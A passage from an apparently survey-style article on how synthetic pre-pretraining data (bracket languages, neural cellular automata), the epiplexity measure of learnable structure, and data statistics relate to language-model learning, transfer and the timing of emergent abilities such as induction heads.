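| Web text | – | – | 3.754 | 6.7 |
| None | – | – | 3.780 | – |

All three bracket languages helped, while copying and random integers did not. The evidence for the second condition, that a C-RASP program can define the language, is much weaker. A single type of bracket satisfies both conditions but led to a higher loss than nested brackets, which satisfy only one. The losses for nested and crossing brackets differ by 0.002, far less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.015. The main advantage of crossing brackets was that they reached their best result with half as much pre-pretraining.

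A first stage on ordinary web text produced two thirds of the improvement that a first stage on crossing brackets did, and each of its tokens appeared to save 6.7 tokens of the same kind of text later. Much of the saving may therefore come from having a separate first stage, with its own gradual increase in the learning rate.

Hu and colleagues also imitated the crossing brackets with random sequences that had the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples. All the imitations worked less well than the actual bracket language, although those that matched longer sequences worked better. This is better evidence that the rule itself matters, because the imitations lack only longer-range structure.

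In a larger test, a model with one billion parameters was trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. With pre-pretraining on crossing brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. The loss at the end of training was only about 0.6 per cent lower, but loss falls so slowly by that stage that even a small improvement normally takes many more tokens.

To find out what the network reused, the team identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for the brackets. After training on text, they kept only these heads active and compared the results with those from random halves. The bracket heads predicted text significantly better and scored higher on a grammar test. This shows that they remained important, but not that they still performed the same operation. Heads that develop early could also become important because later training builds on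 them.

### Random programs and neural cellular automata

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters. This can't add information, but it creates repeated characters and patterns that another network can learn to predict.

A transformer trained on this output predicted six simple kinds of data better than chance, without any training on them, and larger transformers did better. On some of the six, the transformer also beat a model that estimates probabilities by counting short sequences. Bloem found that transformers trained first on this output and then on real data learned faster and generalized better than those trained only on real data.

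*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to larger language models. The automata are grids of 12 by 12 cells in ten colours, and the rule for updating each cell is a small neural network with random parameters. Every training sequence has a new rule, so the language model has to infer it from the earlier grids in that sequence.

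They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, then on text, mathematics or code. Perplexity was up to 6 per cent lower in the main experiments. The largest model, which trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast.

The effects on reasoning were less consistent. With four attempts per question on a collection of reasoning tasks, the model succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.9 per cent without the automata. With one attempt, it did no better (15.0 and 15.4 per cent). On school mathematics problems, accuracy with 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

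Lee and colleagues then reset different parts of the network to random values after the first stage. Resetting the attention layers removed the most benefit. Keeping the other main layers, which process each position separately, worsened performance on web text, probably because those layers had stored details specific to the automata.

### A better starting point for training

The size of a network's random starting parameters affects how well it learns, and pre-pretraining might help mainly by correcting a poorly chosen size. Lee and colleagues tested an initialization that imitates simple statistics of trained weights and found that pre-pretraining on the automata helped more, which ruled out one version of this explanation.

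In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that the gain in one of Lee and colleagues' own set-ups depended on the scale of the initial token vectors. With the original settings, pre-pretraining on automaton data lowered a 400-million-parameter model's perplexity by 5.4 per cent. Reducing the standard deviation of the initial token vectors from 1 to 0.02 lowered the perplexity of the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0 per cent, and pre-pretraining on the automata then made no difference. The researchers didn't search again for the best amount of automaton data with the new settings, but they did tune the training settings extensively in later experiments.

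In those experiments, the value of synthetic data depended on how much text was available. Adding either automata or crossing-bracket data to a fixed amount of text helped models that trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text. By one billion tokens, the benefit had disappeared under the best initialization. This suggests that the networks learned something useful from the synthetic data, but that they can also learn it from enough text.

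Splitting a fixed computing budget between synthetic data and text never gave a lower loss than using it all for text. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of text was a better use of the budget. The result was similar for a model with 881 million parameters and a total of 50 billion tokens.

This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that training first on automata works better than training first on text. One reason may be that earlier studies restarted the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that this worsens the final loss when both stages use text, so the earlier comparisons probably put text at a disadvantage.

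The results also depend on the random seed. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, with three seeds for each combination of settings. For their smallest models, all three runs improved in 20 of 48 combinations, all three got worse in 6, and the other 22 had mixed results. If pre-pretraining had no effect and each run were equally likely to improve or get worse, all three would improve in only about 6 combinations. Pre-pretraining does seem to help on average, but a single run can easily give the wrong impression.

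The benefit was most consistent for English, where seven of eight combinations improved every time. It also depended on how the tokenizer represented the brackets. Gains were consistent in 15 of 24 combinations with Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, but in only 5 of 24 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, which splits the number that stands for each bracket into separate digits.

### Grammar or retrieval?

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, report more lasting gains. They tested models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. Pre-pretraining on crossing brackets raised the average score by about one percentage point, while the same number of extra steps on ordinary text made little difference. At 3 billion parameters, a pre-pretrained model scored slightly higher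 after 63 billion tokens than an ordinary one after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points.

These results don't directly contradict those of Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured loss and found some higher benchmark scores at their smallest computing budget. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the initialization and trained most of their models only once, so part of the gain could still come from a better starting point.

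They also tested what the models had learned. If training on brackets teaches something about grammar, models should become better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammar scores rose clearly in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training text. In all 12, the models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, and in seven the improvement was clear.

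Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore argue that pre-pretraining helps models retrieve specific earlier tokens. To close a bracket, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, and to predict the next state of an automaton, it has to find the corresponding cells in the previous grid. They compared four synthetic tasks at 3 billion parameters:

| Synthetic task | Change in average benchmark score (points) |
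|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 |
| Brackets with markers that identify each pair | +0.9 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 |
| Removing repeated tokens from a list | −7.2 |

Their explanation is that the last task harmed performance because it only requires a model to know whether a token has appeared before, not where. But to write the shortened list in the right order, a model arguably also has to find its place in the original. The copying language in Hu and colleagues' study is also hard to reconcile with this account, because it made models better at repeating lists without lowering their loss on text. Similarity between the synthetic task and the test can explain better retrieval, but it doesn't guarantee a broader benefit.

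### Matching the complexity of the data

Lee and colleagues came closest to using a complexity measure to choose training data. They sorted their automata by gzip ratio, the measure Pandey used to predict scaling laws. Automata with ratios above 50 per cent worked best for web text, and those with ratios between 30 and 40 per cent worked best for code. The web text had a ratio of 60 to 70 per cent and the code had a ratio of 32 per cent, so Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target.

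They found this pattern after training, and in only two kinds of data. If it holds for a third dataset with a ratio of 45 per cent, automata between 40 and 50 per cent should work best. A high ratio can't be enough by itself, since random integers are hard to compress and made Hu and colleagues' models worse. Lee and colleagues also found that, as they added more tokens, automata with only two colours, which tend to produce simpler data, kept improving performance on web text, while the benefit of those with ten or fifteen levelled off.

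Riazhskykh and colleagues expected crossing brackets to help most with languages in which grammatical links between words often cross. They measured how common crossing links are in each language, but found no stable positive correlation between this measure and the benefit from pre-pretraining.

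## Measuring structure relative to a learner with limited compute

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string of bits. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the program plus the seed. Yet if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing, so a network trained on the output would learn no structure from it.

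A short program can also produce data that contains a lot to learn. The rules of chess fit into a small program, but AlphaZero, a system that learned the game by playing against itself, stored megabytes of information in its network. With unlimited computing time, a program could work out the best moves from the rules without storing this information.

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues responded to such cases in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026). They measure data relative to an observer with limited computing time, dividing it into structure that the observer can learn and a remainder that still looks random to it.

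### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Take a dataset X and a time limit T. The candidates are all programs that can, within the limit, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and also generate random samples. Each program P gives a description of X in two parts, the program itself and the data encoded with the program's probabilities:

total length = |P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. If P* is the program with the smallest total, then

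epiplexity S = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Suppose only three programs meet the time limit. The table gives invented lengths in bits for a small dataset and for one ten times as large.

| Program | Program length | Small dataset | Total | Large dataset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 100,000 | 100,050 |
| B | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 60,000 | 62,000 |
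| C | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |

Program B gives the shortest description of the small dataset, which therefore has an epiplexity of 2,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 6,000 bits. For the large dataset, the extra detail in program C saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the program, so the epiplexity rises to 5,000 bits. If a stricter time limit excluded B and C, the epiplexity would fall to 50 bits. Epiplexity therefore depends on the dataset, including its size, and on the observer's time limit.

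Coin flips and simple repeating patterns both have low epiplexity, as they have low sophistication. The difference between the two measures is the time limit. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator with n output bits satisfies

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c

S ≤ c + nε

for an observer whose computing time grows no faster than some power of n. The constant c is small, and ε is the largest advantage that any efficient test has in telling the output from true coin flips. For a secure generator, nε is negligible. The million-bit string therefore has about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

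Another theorem shows that epiplexity isn't always small. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography depends on it. Under that assumption, there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. This guarantee is very weak, because the base-2 logarithm is only about 20 for a million bits and 40 for a trillion, whereas trained networks seem to hold many millions of bits of structure. The proof also relies on counting and doesn't identify any such source, so the claim that text or chess has high epiplexity rests on measurement.

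### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice researchers consider only neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's parameters would be misleading, because a huge network trained on a few examples has learned very little. Finzi and colleagues use two estimators, both of which instead estimate the number of bits needed to describe the training run.

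The simpler one, prequential coding, imagines a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the network's current probabilities, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch. Both sides then train on the batch, so their networks stay identical, and they repeat this for every batch. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. Subtracting the cost of encoding the same data with the trained network leaves an estimate of the information in the network:

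epiplexity ≈ sum over batches of (loss before training on the batch − loss of the final network on it)

This is the area under the training-loss curve above its final value. Here is an invented curve for five blocks of 1,000 tokens, using the last loss as the final value:

| Block | Loss (bits per token) | Loss above final value | Area (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
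| 3 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 800 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The whole transmission takes 23,700 bits. Encoding the 5,000 tokens with the final network would take 16,000 bits, which is the estimated time-bounded entropy for a dataset of this size. The remaining 7,700 bits are the estimated epiplexity. On random tokens, the loss might stay at 8.0 throughout, so the estimated epiplexity would be zero. On a simple repeating pattern, the loss might average 0.5 in the first block and 0 afterwards, so the estimate would be only 500 bits.

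Excess entropy is also an area between a falling curve and its floor, but that curve falls as an observer who already knows the source sees more context, whereas the curve here falls over the course of training.

A badly tuned network learns slowly and leaves a larger area, which could be mistaken for structure in the data. The full procedure therefore tries different network sizes, training lengths and settings within the compute budget and keeps the run with the shortest total description.

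The subtraction is not rigorous, because each of the two code lengths is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, so their difference could be too high or too low. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

### The divergence between teacher and student

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, set out the more rigorous estimator in full. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains only on samples that follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender and receiver both have a copy of the student and the same random seed, so they can generate an identical list of candidate batches from it. The sender chooses one in such a way that the choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number in the list. The cost is approximately the Kullback–Leibler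 divergence between the two networks, so that

epiplexity ≈ sum over training steps of KL(teacher ‖ student)

For example, suppose the teacher considers two tokens equally likely, while the student gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Encoding a token from the teacher with the student's probabilities takes 1.21 bits on average. Of these, 1 bit comes from the randomness of the teacher's choice, which the student doesn't need to learn. The remaining 0.21 bits are the divergence.

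This method gives an explicit code for the student, with a known running time. It takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 1.33 times as much if the teacher's checkpoints are already saved. In practice, Finzi and colleagues found it two to ten times slower than the simpler estimator. The simpler estimator usually gave values several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly, particularly datasets of the same kind.

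The teacher–student code has limits too, because its length can only grow during training and so still counts information that the student has since forgotten. The length also depends on the choice of network. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reached the same loss with shorter codes, despite having more parameters.

### Simple rules that produce different amounts to learn

The elementary cellular automata from the transfer experiments all have equally short rules, but networks can learn very different amounts from them. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given only the starting row:

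| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Falls quickly and levels off |
| 30 | High | Almost none | Does not fall |
| 54 | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

Rule 30 behaves here much like a pseudorandom generator. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and a network without enough compute to apply the rule 48 times can learn these patterns as shortcuts. With much more compute, the epiplexity of Rule 54's data eventually drops.

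In two further experiments, a network had to learn to do something that the program generating the data never does. The first experiment applied rule 30 for four steps to a row of 32 random cells, but hid h of the starting cells from the network. If h is 3, there are eight possible starting rows. A network could apply the rule to all eight and, as it sees each new output cell, discard the rows that conflict with it. The lowest possible loss for the whole output is 3 bits, one for each hidden cell. The networks' loss approached this limit of one bit per hidden cell, and the compute they needed grew exponentially with h, which fits a strategy of trying every possible row. Epiplexity also rose with h while the task stayed within the compute budget.

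The second experiment used random Markov chains with eight symbols, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. The network received all, some or none of the table of these probabilities, followed by 512 symbols from the chain. With the whole table, it only had to look up each probability. With none of it, the network had to estimate the probabilities by counting which symbols followed which. With some entries missing, it needed both methods, and epiplexity was higher than in the other two cases. The loss first fell to the level reachable by looking up the known entries and using overall symbol frequencies for the rest. It later fell to the level that requires both looking up and counting.

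The loss is good evidence about what the networks could compute, although the researchers did not trace either method in the activations. The results also show a weakness in forecasts based on the generator alone. Hiding part of a table barely lengthens the program that draws it, but gives a network more to learn from the output.

### Chess with the moves first or the board first

An ideal observer gets as much total information from learning X and then Y as from learning Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues prove that order matters for observers with limited compute if Y is a scrambled version of X that is easy to compute but hard to undo. Predicting Y and then X takes more bits than predicting X and then Y, and the gap grows faster than log n.

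A similar effect appeared in records of online chess games. One version of the data gave the moves and then the final board, which can be found by playing the moves in order. The other gave the final board first, so a network had to work out which moves could have led to it. The board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although both versions contained the same games. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, where the networks probably learned only superficial patterns.

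The team then fine-tuned the networks on two new tasks. The networks were about equally accurate at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the board-first network was significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

This supports the hypothesis that epiplexity predicts transfer, but there is another explanation. Each test task consists of a board and a question about it. The board-first network was trained with boards as inputs, whereas in the moves-first network's training they were mostly outputs. A fairer test would use tasks whose format resembles neither version of the training data, or resembles the moves-first version more closely.

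### Text, chess and images

At the same compute budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, English web text had the highest epiplexity as measured by the teacher–student estimator, followed by chess games and then small images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99 per cent of it, such as exact pixel values, was random to the networks. Qiu and colleagues also found more learnable structure in text than in images, and very little in random or repeating strings.

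Scaling laws allow rough estimates for larger datasets. If the loss after D tokens is L∞ + B/D^b, the area above the final loss is

epiplexity ≈ B × b/(1 − b) × D^(1−b)

With b = 0.3, ten times as much data gives about five times the epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens, and text again had the highest. Converting images into tokens that stand for larger visual features raised their epiplexity considerably, so the ranking of text and images depends partly on how researchers encode them.

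Finzi and colleagues suggest that the result helps explain why training on text transfers so broadly. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because it involves only a few kinds of data and researchers already knew which transferred best.

### Choosing and generating training data

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, August 2026) tested the measure directly. The team, which shares members with the group behind the measure, trained five language models with 124 million parameters on 15 billion tokens each. Each model saw only one domain of the Pile, a large collection of text: scientific papers from arXiv, code from GitHub, medical papers from PubMed, Wikipedia, or general web pages (PileCC). Models trained on domains with higher epiplexity had higher average accuracy on seven tasks that they hadn't trained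 on (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). The overall size of the parameters, another simple summary of a trained model, did not correlate with accuracy (r = 0.01).

They then turned epiplexity into a method for choosing data, called EpiSelect. During training, it repeatedly fits a scaling law to the loss on each domain and estimates how much epiplexity another token from that domain would add. If domains don't affect one another, the estimate is simple:

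gain per token = b × (current loss − L∞)

Suppose one domain has an exponent of 0.3 and a loss 0.5 above its floor, and another has an exponent of 0.5 and a loss 0.2 above its floor. The gains are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so EpiSelect samples the first domain more often. The full version also estimates how much training on one domain reduces the loss on the others.

The best rival was ADO, an earlier method that favours domains whose loss is falling quickly. Finzi and colleagues had observed that data chosen by ADO had higher epiplexity than ordinary samples from the Pile, and that models trained on it did better on other tasks. But Su and colleagues found that a model trained only on PileCC, the web pages that make up 41 per cent of the version of the Pile they used, outperformed one trained on ADO's selection. A method can therefore do well on the Pile benchmark just by choosing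 more web pages, which also weakens Finzi and colleagues' evidence from ADO.

For their main comparison, Su and colleagues switched to the Common Pile, which has 30 domains, and adjusted the balance between them. These are the average accuracies on ten tasks, in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 0.2 |
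| ADO | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect and ADO do not differ meaningfully on the smaller models. On the larger models, EpiSelect's advantage of half a percentage point exceeds the variation between runs, but there were only three runs. Even a reliable advantage would not establish that epiplexity is the reason, because EpiSelect also differs from ADO in how it models one domain's effects on another.

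EpiGen, a method for generating data, starts with two copies of GPT-2, one that writes text and one that learns from it. The writer receives a reward when a new batch lowers the learner's loss on all the text written so far. This reward avoided the problems of two alternatives. Rewarding text that was easy to predict made the writer repeat itself constantly, and measuring learning only on the newest batch made its output drift towards noise.

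The benefit to the learner was less clear. After fine-tuning, its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 73.9 without synthetic text to 76.7 with EpiGen, but text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 already raised it to 76.0. Su and colleagues describe the differences between methods as small compared with the variation between runs. EpiGen also made the learner slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and it gave no improvement when both networks started from random parameters.

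### Objections and independent tests

Estimating epiplexity takes a training run, so it seems to be of little use as a forecast. Finzi and colleagues reply that researchers can often use loss curves or scaling laws from earlier work. A short run on a small network could also give an early warning about a large one, but none of the studies described here tested this. In the comparison of five domains, Su and colleagues measured epiplexity and accuracy from the same training runs, so they found the correlation only after training.

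The correlation of 0.88 is also based on only five points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval, by a standard calculation, runs from just below 0 to 0.99.

A larger test came in October 2026 from researchers outside the original group. Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs that generate synthetic training data, and kept the rewrites that led to better performance on a target dataset. They estimated the epiplexity of 26 programs by training a fresh network with 690,000 parameters on the output of each. They also measured how well networks of the same size predicted Wikipedia text after training on the synthetic data and then briefly on Wikipedia. Higher epiplexity went with lower perplexity (rank correlation −0.64, p < 0.001). The final loss on the synthetic data, which estimates its time-bounded entropy per token, had no predictive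 value (−0.08). These are the averages for the programs that were not written for puzzles, with epiplexity in nats per token summed over training steps:

| Source of the programs | Number | Epiplexity | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published generators | 1 | 843 | 5.688 |
| Written by hand | 1 | 1,115 | 5.466 |
| Random edits | 3 | 1,380 | 5.471 |
| Language model's first attempt | 3 | 1,427 | 5.455 |
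| After five rounds of rewriting | 3 | 1,579 | 5.296 |
| Final version | 3 | 1,505 | 5.284 |

Epiplexity separated the weakest sources from the strongest, but it was less useful for ranking similar programs. In two of the three searches, the program from the fifth round had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final programs performed slightly better on average. Many of the 26 programs are versions of one another, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Still, the theory predicts the contrast between epiplexity and final loss.

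Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues provide more limited support in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026). They trained one network to write programs and another to predict the programs' output, without any natural data. To check whether the first network improved, they chose several points in its training. For each point, they gathered programs from 16 evenly spaced versions of the network up to that point and trained a new network with one million parameters on the programs' output. Collections that extended to later points had higher epiplexity and led to better predictions of text, audio and images. But both measurements rose during the first network's training, so any other property of the data that changed steadily over the same period would have shown a similar correlation. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also applies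 the measure to models that train on data they generate, but uses it to diagnose how much they can learn from that data, not to test transfer.

All of these tests use the less rigorous estimator, the area under the loss curve, or a close variant of it. Finzi and colleagues defend it as a rough way to rank datasets because its rankings mostly agree with those of the stricter teacher–student method. The agreement is weaker across different kinds of data, so Gu and colleagues' result is safer to interpret than a comparison between text and video would be. Repeating Gu and colleagues' 26 measurements with the teacher–student method would show whether the correlation depends on the estimator.

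The most important objection for forecasting is that epiplexity measures the amount of structure in bits but doesn't identify the algorithm or the geometry that a network will learn. In the Markov-chain experiment, for instance, the researchers recognized the two methods from loss levels they had calculated from the generator, not from the epiplexity. The golden mean and even processes would also have almost the same epiplexity, because programs of nearly equal length describe them. Finzi and colleagues accept this limit and state that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

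*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) uses two artificial datasets to show that data with more structure can be less useful for a later task. The first dataset had a highly regular background but contained the pattern needed for the later task in only 10 per cent of sequences. The second had a less regular background and contained the pattern in 95 per cent. The first dataset scored higher in all three runs on a measure meant to reflect learned structure. On the later task, which had an altered background, training on the second dataset gave results that were 25 and 47 percentage points higher in two runs and less than one point lower in the third.

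The score in Li's experiment was essentially the lowest loss the network reached, so the experiment does not test epiplexity itself. A string of zeros would get the best score but has almost no epiplexity. The underlying argument still applies, because a network can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task.

*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a similar result for a formula that others had proposed as a fast approximation of epiplexity. The formula scores a network's internal representations. Two representations can have the same score even though a linear classifier can classify every example correctly from one and only guess from the other.

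## Whether data statistics can forecast sudden capabilities

To forecast an emergent capability from the training data, researchers must predict when a particular ability will suddenly appear, even though the average loss may hardly change when it does. They have partly succeeded for small models and artificial tasks.

### Whether the jumps are real

Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that many abilities appear sharply once language models pass a certain size. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the accuracy per token rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent, the score rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent. Partial credit would show steady progress, but it can also mislead. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues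 point out that one such metric gives 22 and 11 the same score when the right answer to a sum is 21.

More recent evidence suggests that some jumps are real. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct next token, a score with no cut-off, in the public Pythia models. In tasks such as continuing a repeated list of numbers, the probability stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of a model at most 1,000 training steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps. The tasks were elementary, and the models had at most 410 million parameters.

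The timing also varied between runs. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten runs with different random starting parameters for each of five model sizes. Larger models usually acquired an ability earlier, and some smaller models never acquired it. An ability can therefore seem to appear at a certain model size only because training ended before the smaller models had acquired it. A measure of the data gives the same forecast for all ten runs, so at best it can predict their average timing or the share that succeed.

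### Which data produces in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that it appears when the training data is bursty, meaning that items come in clusters, and contains many rare classes. It was also stronger when an item's meaning varied with context. Natural language has all these properties. Recurrent networks trained on such data did not acquire the ability, so these properties alone aren't enough to predict in-context learning.

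Much of the later work concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They normally require at least two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record the preceding token at each position.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on English web text and fitted an equation for the number of parameter updates before induction heads form:

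updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Aoyama and colleagues' equation uses B, the number of sequences in each update, and C, the length of each sequence in tokens, to predict when induction heads will form. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, they should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but Aoyama and colleagues had fitted the equation to trained models, so the correlation mainly shows how well it describes those models. B and C are also training settings, not statistics of the text.

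They then varied how many chunks of text contained a repeated pair of tokens, without changing B or C. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30 per cent of the chunks contained repeats. The effect on timing was not significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12), but they tested too few settings to rule it out. In further experiments, they could roughly separate data that produces induction heads from data that doesn't using two statistics, how often pairs repeat and how reliable the repetition is. These statistics are therefore better at predicting whether the heads form than when they form.

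### Why learning where to look is sudden

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) derived the timing of emergence from a simple model of attention. The model's input is a sequence of T random vectors of d numbers each, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model has to learn to attend to the last vector and to apply the right transformation.

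At first, attention is spread evenly, so the last vector gets only 1/T of the weight and the model learns the transformation slowly. It can't learn where to look until the transformation is partly right. Let w be the progress on the transformation and a the extra attention score of the last vector. Near the start of training,

rate of change of w = (1 + a) / (√d × T)

rate of change of a = w / (√d × T)

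Each quantity speeds up the other, so both grow roughly exponentially. The loss stays almost flat, then drops sharply. The plateau's length is proportional to √d × T, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, it starts with B times as much attention, and the plateau is 1/B as long.

The table compares the exponents from this theory with those that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to the measured plateaus.

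| | Sequence length T | Dimension d | Repetitions B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Simple attention model | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.99 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.80 | 1.29 | −0.80 |

The theoretical exponents, derived from the equations alone, are almost exactly right for the simple model, but for the transformer they get only the direction of each effect right. The theory predicts that the plateau doubles when d is four times larger, but in the transformer it became about six times longer. The optimizer, the architecture and details of the task all changed the exponents, so nobody could have forecast the transformer's timing without training some transformers first.

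The training data also affected how soon a transformer learned a task that requires an induction head. The transformer saw a list of paired tokens and then had to complete one of the pairs. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times longer. Repeating the relevant pair within the list made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and using some tokens as the query more often than others made it appear up to twice as soon. But with too much repetition, the networks learned strategies that failed on lists without it, such as choosing the most frequent value.

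Baherwani and colleagues found a similar bottleneck in the Pythia models. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump in ability and imposed them on the model as it was just before the jump. This gave the earlier model most of the ability it lacked.

They also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, each sequence has S random bits followed by S more, each of which is the parity of a fixed subset of the first S. All the subsets have the same size, s. The lowest possible loss is the same for every s, because the first half is random and determines the second. Yet with S = 16, a one-layer transformer could learn the task when s was 3 but struggled when s was about 8. With S = 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless s was 1 or 32.

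The entropy rate of the training data does not help forecast that a model will suddenly learn a rule that depends on only some of its input bits, but the length of the rule's description does. Specifying which 3 of 16 bits the rule uses takes about 9 bits, specifying 8 of 16 takes about 14, and specifying 16 of 32 takes about 29.

The second task shows that the length of the rule doesn't reliably predict the length of the plateau either. The data came from cellular automata with four colours and up to hundreds of random rules, each of which takes 128 bits to write down. Adding rules, or applying a rule several times between rows, did not change the plateau's length. Longer rows lengthened it, and with 512 cells per row, the transformers made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the transformers' attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau shrank to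 about 100 steps regardless of row length.

How hard these tasks are to learn depends mostly on how hard it is for the network to find the relevant positions, which also depends on its architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions with a fixed learned matrix instead of attention, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automata.

### A percolation threshold in a formal language

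Lubana and colleagues predicted how the point at which a model gains an ability should change with the number of facts in the data. They generated sentences such as "tall man slowly walked to small library" from a grammar and a set of constraints on which words go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The main version had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes.

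A transformer learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together. Soon afterwards, it improved at two other tasks, unscrambling sentences and writing sentences that contain given words. Lubana and colleagues propose reserving the word "emergence" for cases like this, in which several tasks improve together because the network has learned a structure they share.

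The network took longer to learn which descriptions fit which entities. The training data included only some of the valid pairs, so the network had to infer the rest. For instance, if "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, a property seen only with "man" probably suits "lawyer" too.

Lubana and colleagues compare this to percolation, the sudden formation of one large connected cluster as links are added to a network. Suppose a class has E entities and K properties, and the network has seen a fraction p of the possible pairs. Each entity is then linked to about pK properties, and each of those to about pE entities, so each entity leads to about p²EK others. Below 1, these chains soon die out. Above 1, they join much of the class into one cluster. The threshold is therefore

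p = 1 / √(EK)

which corresponds to √(EK) pairs. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but about 402 are enough to reach the threshold.

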